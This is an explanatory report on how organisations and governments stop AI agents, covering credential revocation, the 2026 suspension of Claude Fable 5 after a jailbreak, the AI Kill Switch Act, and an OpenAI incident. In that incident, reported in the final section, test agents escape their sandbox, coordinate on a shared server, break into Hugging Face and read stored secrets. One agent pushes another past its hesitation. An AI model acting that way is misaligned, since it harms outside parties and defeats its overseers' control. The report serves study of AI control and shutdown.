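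The order service could instead keep a list of blocked agents and check it on every request. MuleSoft's quarantine works much like this at the gateway, which rejects a blocked agent's identifier even if the token containing it is genuine and unexpired. The block takes effect without waiting for the token to expire, but only at services that check the list.

The identity company Okta offers a kill switch that stops an agent from obtaining new tokens. To use it, administrators have to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorisation server, which issues the tokens. A service that checks tokens locally could still accept one the agent already holds. The switch is manual, so policy violations and odd behaviour don't trigger it automatically.

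NHIMG, which publishes a journal on machine identities, warns that revocation becomes fragmented when an agent works across several cloud services that manage their tokens separately. The refund agent might hold one credential for orders, another for payments and a third for email. In an emergency, staff would have to revoke all three, probably in three different places, so they would need an up-to-date list beforehand.

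### Work that outlives the agent

Even if every service rejects the agent's credentials, other systems may continue work they have already accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a queue and a reservation as examples. At the shop, the refund agent might queue a request for a replacement coffee machine at the warehouse, and the warehouse system would reserve one.

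Staff then discover that the agent has been approving fraudulent claims. They cancel its task and receive a confirmation, revoke its token, and see that its process has exited. But the request is still in the queue, and an hour later a worker (a program that carries out queued jobs) picks it up and ships the coffee machine.

Each sign that the agent has stopped is genuine, but none of them covers the queue:

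| What staff see | What it proves | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed cancellation | A system accepted the cancellation or tried to carry it out | Sub-agents, queued messages and prepared actions may finish |
| A process exit | One program has ended | Work it handed to other systems may continue |
| A revoked token | The issuer no longer treats that token as valid | Credentials derived from it may still work, and services may finish jobs they accepted earlier |

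The worker threads that survived cancellation in the framework tests are an example of this problem within one program, and sub-agents can create it on a larger scale. If the refund agent gives part of its task to a sub-agent with its own credential, revoking the first agent's token may leave the second credential valid. Similarly, a gateway that blocks the first agent by its identifier may not block a sub-agent that uses a different one.

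Shutting down the warehouse worker would stop the shipment, but also ordinary orders from the sales department. Zhu and Wang therefore trace each job back to whoever originally authorised it. The worker must drop jobs that depend on the refund agent's authority and may continue with jobs that sales authorised. If both authorised the same job, it could continue under the sales department's authority after a fresh check. The system would have to record that change so that nobody could save a fraudulent job by relabelling it.

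### Confirming that nothing is left

Zhu and Wang also propose a procedure for establishing that the agent's authority can no longer cause new actions:

1. A central record retires the agent's authority, so nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. Every service that can carry out an action sets up a fence. From then on, it refuses any action that depends on the retired authority.
3. Each service reports the work it accepted before its fence and anything still open.
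4. A coordinating program matches every message sent between services with one outcome: accepted, refused or expired.

A service must put its fence at the last point where it can still refuse an action. For the coffee machine, that point is when the warehouse commits to the shipment, because the worker may never check the agent's token again after the request enters the queue. An action can still get through between the first two steps, but the service must then produce a receipt showing that it accepted the action before its fence.

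The matching in the last step is necessary because two services can each correctly report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them. That message would still cause an action when it arrived.

The procedure can give three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the evidence accounts for all the work on the list and no new action can depend on the retired authority. "Not quiescent" means that there is evidence that something is still live, such as an open job. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory. Neither a timeout nor an agent's assurance that it has stopped ever changes either of the last two verdicts to "quiescent".

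All 17 of Zhu and Wang's tests had the expected result. An action scheduled before the stop still took effect in the two tests that only cancelled the task and in one that retired the authority centrally but set up no fence. The late action was rejected in two tests that added a fence, in one with a restart, and in one where an outdated process tried to act. A separately written checking program accepted the records of all 17 tests and rejected 44 deliberately altered versions.

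The tests used no outside providers, so they support the logic of the procedure but not the assumption that a payment company or a courier would set up a fence at a customer's request. If an outside service can't confirm its state in any way, the verdict is indeterminate, and a shop that relies on such services would probably get that verdict often. Like SoundGate's proofs, the guarantees assume complete mediation, so the procedure could report success while an action is pending at a service missing from the list.

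### Stopping an agent that the business needs

The main objection to an abrupt stop is that it can break work the business depends on. The refund agent may have paid a customer but not yet updated the order, so an employee who takes over the case could pay again. Other customers may be waiting for replies. MuleSoft argues that on most platforms the only option is to shut down the software that runs the agent, which also stops every healthy agent on it. Staff who expect this damage hesitate when the evidence is unclear, and a small incident can grow while they wait.

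A graduated response is meant to avoid this by slowing or restricting the agent before shutting it down. The shop might first limit the agent to one call every ten seconds, then remove its ability to send email or make payments, and finally block its access to the model. MuleSoft recommends deciding in advance what a soft and a hard stop mean for each critical agent, and choosing the hard stop when waiting is the greater risk.

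Restricting an agent in stages, however, leaves more time for harm. An agent making two calls a second makes 1,200 in ten minutes. If staff slow it to one call every ten seconds while they investigate, it makes 60 in the same time, a reduction of 95%. But if each call exports a different customer's record, 60 more customers have their details exposed. The delay grows if a person has to approve every stage.

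The choice between slowing the agent and cutting off a tool depends on whether the shop can reverse the harm. If the agent has been setting the wrong status on orders, slowing it is reasonable because staff can correct the statuses later. If it is emailing customer records to a stranger, the shop should cut off its email access immediately. The shop can leave order lookups running if the records have no other way out, so stopping one tool completely may cause little disruption elsewhere.

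MuleSoft also argues that it makes sense to stop an agent early because restoring it is easy, so a false alarm would lose only a few seconds. That may be true of an agent that summarises documents, but for the refund agent, the harm depends on what happened during the stop. MuleSoft claims that a restore returns the agent to the exact state it held before, without manual data repair. If a customer phoned during the stop and a member of staff paid the refund, an agent that resumes from its old state may pay it again. Staff would need to check the unfinished cases before restoring the agent's access.

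## Shutdown by government order: Claude Fable 5 and the AI Kill Switch Act

A government order can leave a company without the model behind its agent, even if neither the company nor its vendors want to stop the agent. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers worldwide. Six weeks later, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the government a shutdown power designed for AI.

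Anthropic had released the models three days before the order. Both run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations for defensive security work.

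### The events of 12 June

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

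The times below are in US Eastern time and come from Axios and from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

| Time on Friday 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 |
| About 1:15 pm | Officials call Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat |
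| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives notice of the export controls |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that imposed the controls. They required Anthropic to get a licence to distribute the models "to all destinations worldwide" or to share them with people who were not US citizens. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company didn't comply.

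Access ended nearly nine hours after the call and about four and a half hours after the letter arrived. It isn't clear how much of that time Anthropic needed for the technical work. Much of the delay came from the argument over whether to stop the models, which a faster switch would not have shortened.

### Why a limit on some users became a stop for all

The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It could therefore comply at once only by suspending everyone's access.

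An internet address shows roughly where a request comes from, and Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out. But the address doesn't show whether a user in Chicago is American or Canadian. Checking nationality is even harder with business customers, because their software sends many of the requests. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned that the restriction could extend to internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that passes prompts to the models. If the shop's refund agent had used Fable 5, Anthropic would have seen requests from the shop's server but not which employees were using the replies.

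Accounts also differed on who counted as foreign. The Times reported that the order covered green-card holders, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the export rules do not define them as foreign. A company facing criminal penalties has good reason to choose the wider reading.

Feldgoise and colleagues suggest a narrower measure, in which a provider could block a malicious user of a commercial model by filtering internet addresses or restricting API access. This works when someone knows which accounts are causing the trouble. In June the government instead named a class of people, and Anthropic had no way to block only that class.

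### What customers lost

Customers who had bought access through another company lost it too. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, said in a notice preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models "for all users in all regions". Anthropic therefore needed Amazon's cooperation to complete the shutdown. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry also had to restore Fable 5 later. Buying the same model through several clouds does not protect a customer when the model's developer withdraws it.

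Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that running sessions failed and new requests quietly went to Opus 4.8. The site is sponsored and gives no evidence for this, and the automatic switch may not have happened on every platform. A quiet switch is convenient, but the refund agent would keep working on a model that the shop might never have tested with its refund rules, and staff might not notice until the decisions changed.

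Some companies may not have known they depended on Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig noted that certain integrations adopt the newest model automatically, and advised customers to search their model names, aliases and fallback rules for hidden uses. It also advised them to check customer commitments and data rules before moving work to another model, and to record which substitute they used. The shop could do most of this in advance by testing an older model on past refund cases and keeping it ready.

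Security teams had fewer alternatives. They had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test defences, and Anthropic had opened it to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said the halt gave defenders less time to prepare before attackers made full use of such models. More than a hundred technology and security executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

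A contract with a second provider would have helped only partly. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models in late June only to a small group of partners that the US government had approved. A customer who needed the strongest available model could find two American providers restricted in the same month. The shop would have fared better than such a customer, since an older model from either company could probably handle refunds.

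### How access returned

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

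The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide the next day, while AWS was still working to restore it. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations, as it had been before the order.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier against the technique in Amazon's report, which the company says blocks it more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so the restored model was slightly less useful to some customers.

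This remedy was much narrower than the shutdown. It automatically redirects one kind of request to an older model and leaves everything else running. But Anthropic and the government needed more than two weeks to agree on it, and a narrow fix can't help in the first few hours unless it already exists.

Anthropic also made broader commitments to give government evaluators earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, quickly share significant jailbreaks and its responses to them, and provide computing power for government research. It would work with other companies on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would score how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. This might help officials and providers agree sooner on whether a jailbreak justifies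 stopping a model. The law firm Spencer Fane called the settlement a *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The administration feared that people could use the jailbreak to reach the hacking abilities that Fable 5's safeguards block. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pass the bar Mythos had set and so did not count as national security threats.

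Officials were also worried about China, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). The White House told Axios that Anthropic had made an earlier Mythos model available to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic replied in the same Axios article, *They screwed us*, that the company had revoked this access without any threat of export controls.

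Accounts also differ on how Anthropic responded to the warning. David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak and that "Dario refused". But a person briefed on Amodei's conversations told the Times that Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns.

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the evening of the order. The company objected that the letter gave no details of the threat. Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow, saying that a user asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It argued that no provider can yet prevent every jailbreak, so requiring every provider to withdraw a model over one like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

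Anthropic's later tests support its view that the jailbreak was minor. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who received the report from Anthropic, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. Several officials told the Times that Amazon's document was misleading.

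Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. Asked about the reported warning from Amazon's chief executive, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI, the department's centre for testing AI models. His account is hard to reconcile with the Times' report that the department's testing of Fable had not revealed significant concerns. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

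### Whether the order was lawful

Export law normally covers goods, software and technical information that leave the country or reach a foreign person. The June order treated access to a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this novel. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software isn't an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

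The order also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern, but knows of no precedent for extending that rule to every foreign person.

Inside the United States, the department can control the "release" of technology to a foreign national. Harvard Law Review doubts that a chat with Fable 5 is a release, because the user never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The department could reply that users can collect enough answers to train a rival model, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because the rules already exempt compiled programs, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from them.

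A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Members of the House had already questioned it in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), and at the July hearing Democrats criticised the use of private letters to individual companies instead of public rules. Kessler replied that such letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from other departments. Lieu, one of the Kill Switch Act's sponsors, complains instead that the government had to improvise with a "blunt trade instrument" and had no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

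### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. It covers AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it offers such a system to others through a programming interface or a hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The shop is far below these thresholds. A cloud platform that resells a model could be above them, and covering the platform would be useful if the provider can't complete a stop without its help.

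Within 90 days, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to write rules requiring every covered company to maintain four capabilities:

- stop inference
- end users' access to the system
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS considers a risk
- shut the system down.

DHS would also have to consider requiring a graduated response, similar to the one a company might use on a single agent. The company could slow the model, limit its users or computing power, disable one capability, suspend the system, or shut it down. It could also move operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. This may be the bill's most valuable measure for customers, but DHS could leave it out of the final rules.

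The emergency power begins with a "covered incident". DHS could order a company to act only after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that one of these had occurred:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
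- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing, including red-teaming (attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses).

The Act sets a minimum amount of harm only for unintended conduct. Suppose an attacker's hidden instruction makes the refund agent email ten customer records to a stranger. The agent is pursuing a goal that nobody at the shop or the provider intended, so this is a loss of control under a literal reading. If the agent's model were large enough for the Act to cover it, the provider would have to report the leak to DHS within 15 days of learning about it. DHS could in principle also issue an order, but the order would have to be proportionate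 to the incident, and it would be hard to justify more than suspending one account.

A company that receives an order must carry it out and confirm to DHS that it has done so. It must also preserve the model's weights and operating records, and notify operators and users where practicable. DHS must then verify that the model has stopped, through an audit, an inspection or similar means, and report to Congress.

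The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. DHS must decide within five days, and if it doesn't reply, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Ordinary violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. A company that defied an order for as long as the June controls lasted could owe up to $360 million.

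### How the Act would have applied in June

DHS would probably not have been able to use the Act against Fable 5. The Act is mainly about systems that act against their developers' or operators' intentions, whereas a jailbroken model does what its user asks. Fable 5 had not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything from a monitor, and nobody had reported deaths or damage on the scale the bill requires. A lawyer might argue that a jailbroken model has altered its own safety restrictions, which the bill lists as an example of losing control. But Amazon's researchers, not the model, got around those restrictions, and their work looks very much like structured testing.

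The revenue threshold is another obstacle. The bill counts revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year, and Fable 5 was three days old. If "technology" means the individual model, every new model is exempt until at least the following January. DHS could instead count revenue from all Claude models, and then Anthropic would almost certainly qualify. The bill requires DHS to update its definitions every year, so DHS could settle the question by rule.

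The sponsors promise more than this. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, presents the bill as a response to both the June shutdown and a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by an agent running on OpenAI's models. It also mentions models with "insufficient guardrails", but the bill does not count weak guardrails alone as a covered incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the OpenAI incident began inside a structured test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover that either. The bill's text is date-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, and Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) also treats the breach as an example the sponsors added later.

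If DHS had found a covered incident anyway, the proportionality requirement would have favoured something narrower than a worldwide stop. Anthropic could have suspended a risky pattern of use, which is close to what the new classifier does, but someone would still have had to identify the pattern accurately enough to block it. Anthropic would also have received an answer to its request for reconsideration by 19 June at the latest, with silence counting as a refusal. In fact, the government allowed the first partial return a week after that date.

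Customers would have gained less, because they were entitled to notice only where practicable, and it could have arrived after the model stopped. Only the company under the order could appeal, so the shop couldn't contest the loss of a model it depended on. The bill also doesn't change export law, so unless a court ruled against the Commerce Department, a future secretary could avoid the Act's conditions entirely by sending another letter like Lutnick's.

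### Models that people have already downloaded

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. The developer can't stop inference on downloaded copies or end anyone's access to them. If the developer also hosts the model, it could obey an order by shutting down the hosted version, but downloaded copies could still run.

The bill hardly deals with this. It requires companies to preserve weights after an order, and it instructs DHS to consider how developers make weights available when updating the definitions of who and what is covered. Its four capabilities all depend on the company controlling the running system. A developer that only publishes weights may not be covered, because the bill applies to companies that offer a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. Lieu seems to be thinking of models whose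 weights the developer keeps private. In an August interview published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), he based the case for urgency on "advanced closed-weight models".

The same gap appeals to customers. After the June shutdown, some company founders argued that running a downloadable model was the only real protection against losing access, and the Chinese developer MiniMax advertised its own model on that basis. The shop could keep such a model as a fallback that no provider can withdraw. The shop, rather than the provider, would then have to be able to stop the model in an emergency.

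### Support, criticism and prospects

Supporters argue that no law guarantees that a developer can stop its most powerful models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares the bill to the brakes that let cars go fast, and expects customers to prefer agents that their developers can shut down. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, though those voters may still disagree about when the government should be allowed to use it. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, supports the bill but wants further measures.

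TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a shutdown order could interrupt companies that rely on a model. The bill requires DHS to weigh disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but doesn't mention disruption to ordinary businesses. A customer with a tested fallback would suffer much less. McEachran (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, which advises organisations to plan for a shutdown.

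Several criticisms of the June order apply to any discretionary shutdown power. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Bloomberg Government that companies would spend their time competing for political favours instead of building better products. Another expert feared that developers would stop cooperating voluntarily with government testing if the results could lead to a shutdown. The bill reduces these risks by defining the incidents, requiring a report to Congress and allowing court review. But the department that issues an order also decides the first appeal, and a model could be offline for weeks before a court ruled.

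As of late November 2026, the bill (H.R. 9917) was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take office in January. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, the party's fourth-highest post in the chamber, on 18 November, so he will have more influence if he has to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, recalls that before the elections President Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. The bill's Republican co-sponsor may make a veto less likely.

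### Other duties to be able to stop AI

Other American proposals are at an early stage. Feldgoise and colleagues list S. 5417, a Senate bill, among the measures that would require kill switches. In *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in mid-September that senators expected no quick progress on what may be the same bill, or on two other AI bills. In the House, Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September. The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have NIST, the federal standards institute, develop standards and guidelines for controlling agents.

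California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Congress is debating how much states should be allowed to regulate AI. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill, would bar states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

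Article 14 of the EU AI Act is already law but doesn't yet apply. It places a general duty on providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An ordinary refund agent usually wouldn't count as high-risk.

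The safe-state requirement goes further than cutting off a model. If it applied to a refund agent, stopping the agent after it had paid a customer but before it had closed the order might not be enough, because the customer could be refunded again. Article 14 also lets the people who oversee the system day to day stop it without a government finding that an incident has occurred. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

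## How long OpenAI took to stop its agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI began stopping them on 19 July, eight days after the break-in started and nearly eight weeks after one of its teams first saw signs of trouble. Staff had a way to end the test runs but had decided against using it three weeks earlier. The delay occurred because people didn't recognise that a stop was necessary, not because models resisted shutdown, which laboratory experiments test separately.

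The agents were running in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could see the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated sandbox to contain the agents. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI sells a version of that model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

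### Who knew what

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | Apparently nothing |
| About 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission | One team sees the messages and the internet use |
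| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about network scanning | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that no stop is required |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic crashes a server | Responders find that an intruder has administrator access to it |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume | The leaders of the response don't know about the agents' messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
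| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a breach | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool raises an alert about unusual use of credentials | Staff investigate |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders start stopping the runs | Staff have linked the alert to ExploitGym, but not yet to Hugging Face |

An agent in a training run left the note of 12 May on a server that agents used to install software, because it needed a file it couldn't reach. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board for agents that should have been working separately.

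The team that noticed this in late May could have prompted an early stop, but the leaders who handled the July incident still didn't know about the message board. OpenAI concedes that it was weak at escalating early warnings and is still reviewing why. Its planned remedies suggest that one reason was that the behaviour didn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident, so it may not have been clear who should act.

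Because OpenAI missed the signs in May, training continued and rewarded agents that had used improvised channels to complete their tasks. OpenAI thinks this probably made the research model more likely to come up with the idea of a message board during the July evaluations.

On 27 June the alert did reach people, and they correctly traced it to agents using the server as a message board. OpenAI doesn't say why they let the run continue, but a hacking test is meant to produce activity that looks like hacking, so there was an obvious innocent explanation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this alert among several warnings that the company failed to act on.

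The response on 5 July was much firmer. Staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the server. These steps dealt with the compromised server, but the agents that had compromised it went back to work two days later. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in at Hugging Face as it happened. The company already had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) for signs of misconduct. They covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations.

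Only the agents themselves hesitated. One recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued as if it had received permission. Some agents refused to take part, but the others carried on.

The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, which the agents had gone on to attack. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while investigating its breach, and had come across the address of an OpenAI server. The programmer Simon Willison, who pieced together a timeline from OpenAI's talk at a security conference, writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that this was how OpenAI found out it was responsible for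 the breach. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, two days before the AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress.

### From the alert to a complete stop

Responders took five and a half hours from the alert on 19 July to begin stopping the runs. That is under 3% of the 205 hours since agents had first extracted credentials from Hugging Face, so a faster reaction would have barely shortened the total delay. It would still have been worthwhile, because during those five and a half hours the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of a machine in its research cluster. An agent with the right credentials might be able to blind the monitoring that a stop depends on.

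The stop itself took much longer to complete:

- By 20 July, OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs. Responders had also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut down six of their workloads.
- By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family.
- On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference on the research model and on models derived from it.
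- On 29 July, staff shut down one more version from the same family, which they had missed earlier.

The missed version was handling little traffic, which probably made it easy to overlook. Staff can only stop what is on their list, as with the shop's scattered credentials.

### The new procedure

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, on the latest models it intended to release. The pause lasted two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported the pause in August, along with new security rules. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer.

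OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For Astra, a stronger model that the company believes may have critical hacking abilities, the requirement covers all inference with tools.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of monitoring before a person becomes involved. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more capable and expensive AI systems, which examine the agent's reasoning, its tool use and the whole sequence of events. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

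If the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Press accounts describe the 30-minute limit that follows in different ways. CyberScoop, for example, reports that staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI's own text contains two limits of the same length:

1. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring brings concerning activity to light.
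2. For the most severe alerts, the teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after monitoring first detected a problem, even if everyone met both limits. Neither limit covers any misbehaviour before detection. The second limit probably matters more, because it reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the second limit, the same uncertainty would have been a reason to pause if the system had classed the alert as severe.

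People made the final decision under the August procedure. OpenAI was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page. It said fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems was an end goal.

By November it had moved closer to that goal. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and can stop them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, explains that the monitoring can now either raise an alert or pause a job directly, depending on the risk. A stop works like this:

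1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job.
2. Control Room marks the job as stopped.
3. When the job next asks the model for output, the inference software checks whether it still has permission and refuses.

The whole process takes up to 35 seconds, because the inference software can briefly rely on the saved result of an earlier permission check. Access tokens that a service checks locally have the same weakness, but may stay usable for an hour. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the inference software refuses all requests from covered jobs until Control Room is working again. Control Room already covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models.

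With this system, the switch accounts for about 1% of the longest delay that the two 30-minute limits allow. It cuts off only the model's output, so in July it would have left the agents' 22 administrator accounts in place for responders to find and remove.

### Whether the new monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents first extracted credentials there at 04:38 on 11 July, so the page would have arrived before 04:38 on 10 July. Staff following the 30-minute rule would then have paused the run about a day before the breach.

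This is good evidence that the agents left signs a monitor could find. Their reasoning was often open about what they were doing. One agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." A monitor that reads such reasoning has an advantage over a tool that watches only network traffic, at least while models keep writing this plainly.

The estimate is weaker evidence about the next incident. During its investigation, OpenAI used what it had learned to make the monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, so they should do well on the same events but might do worse on an unfamiliar kind of misconduct. A reconstruction of one incident also doesn't show how many harmless runs the monitors would have flagged that week.

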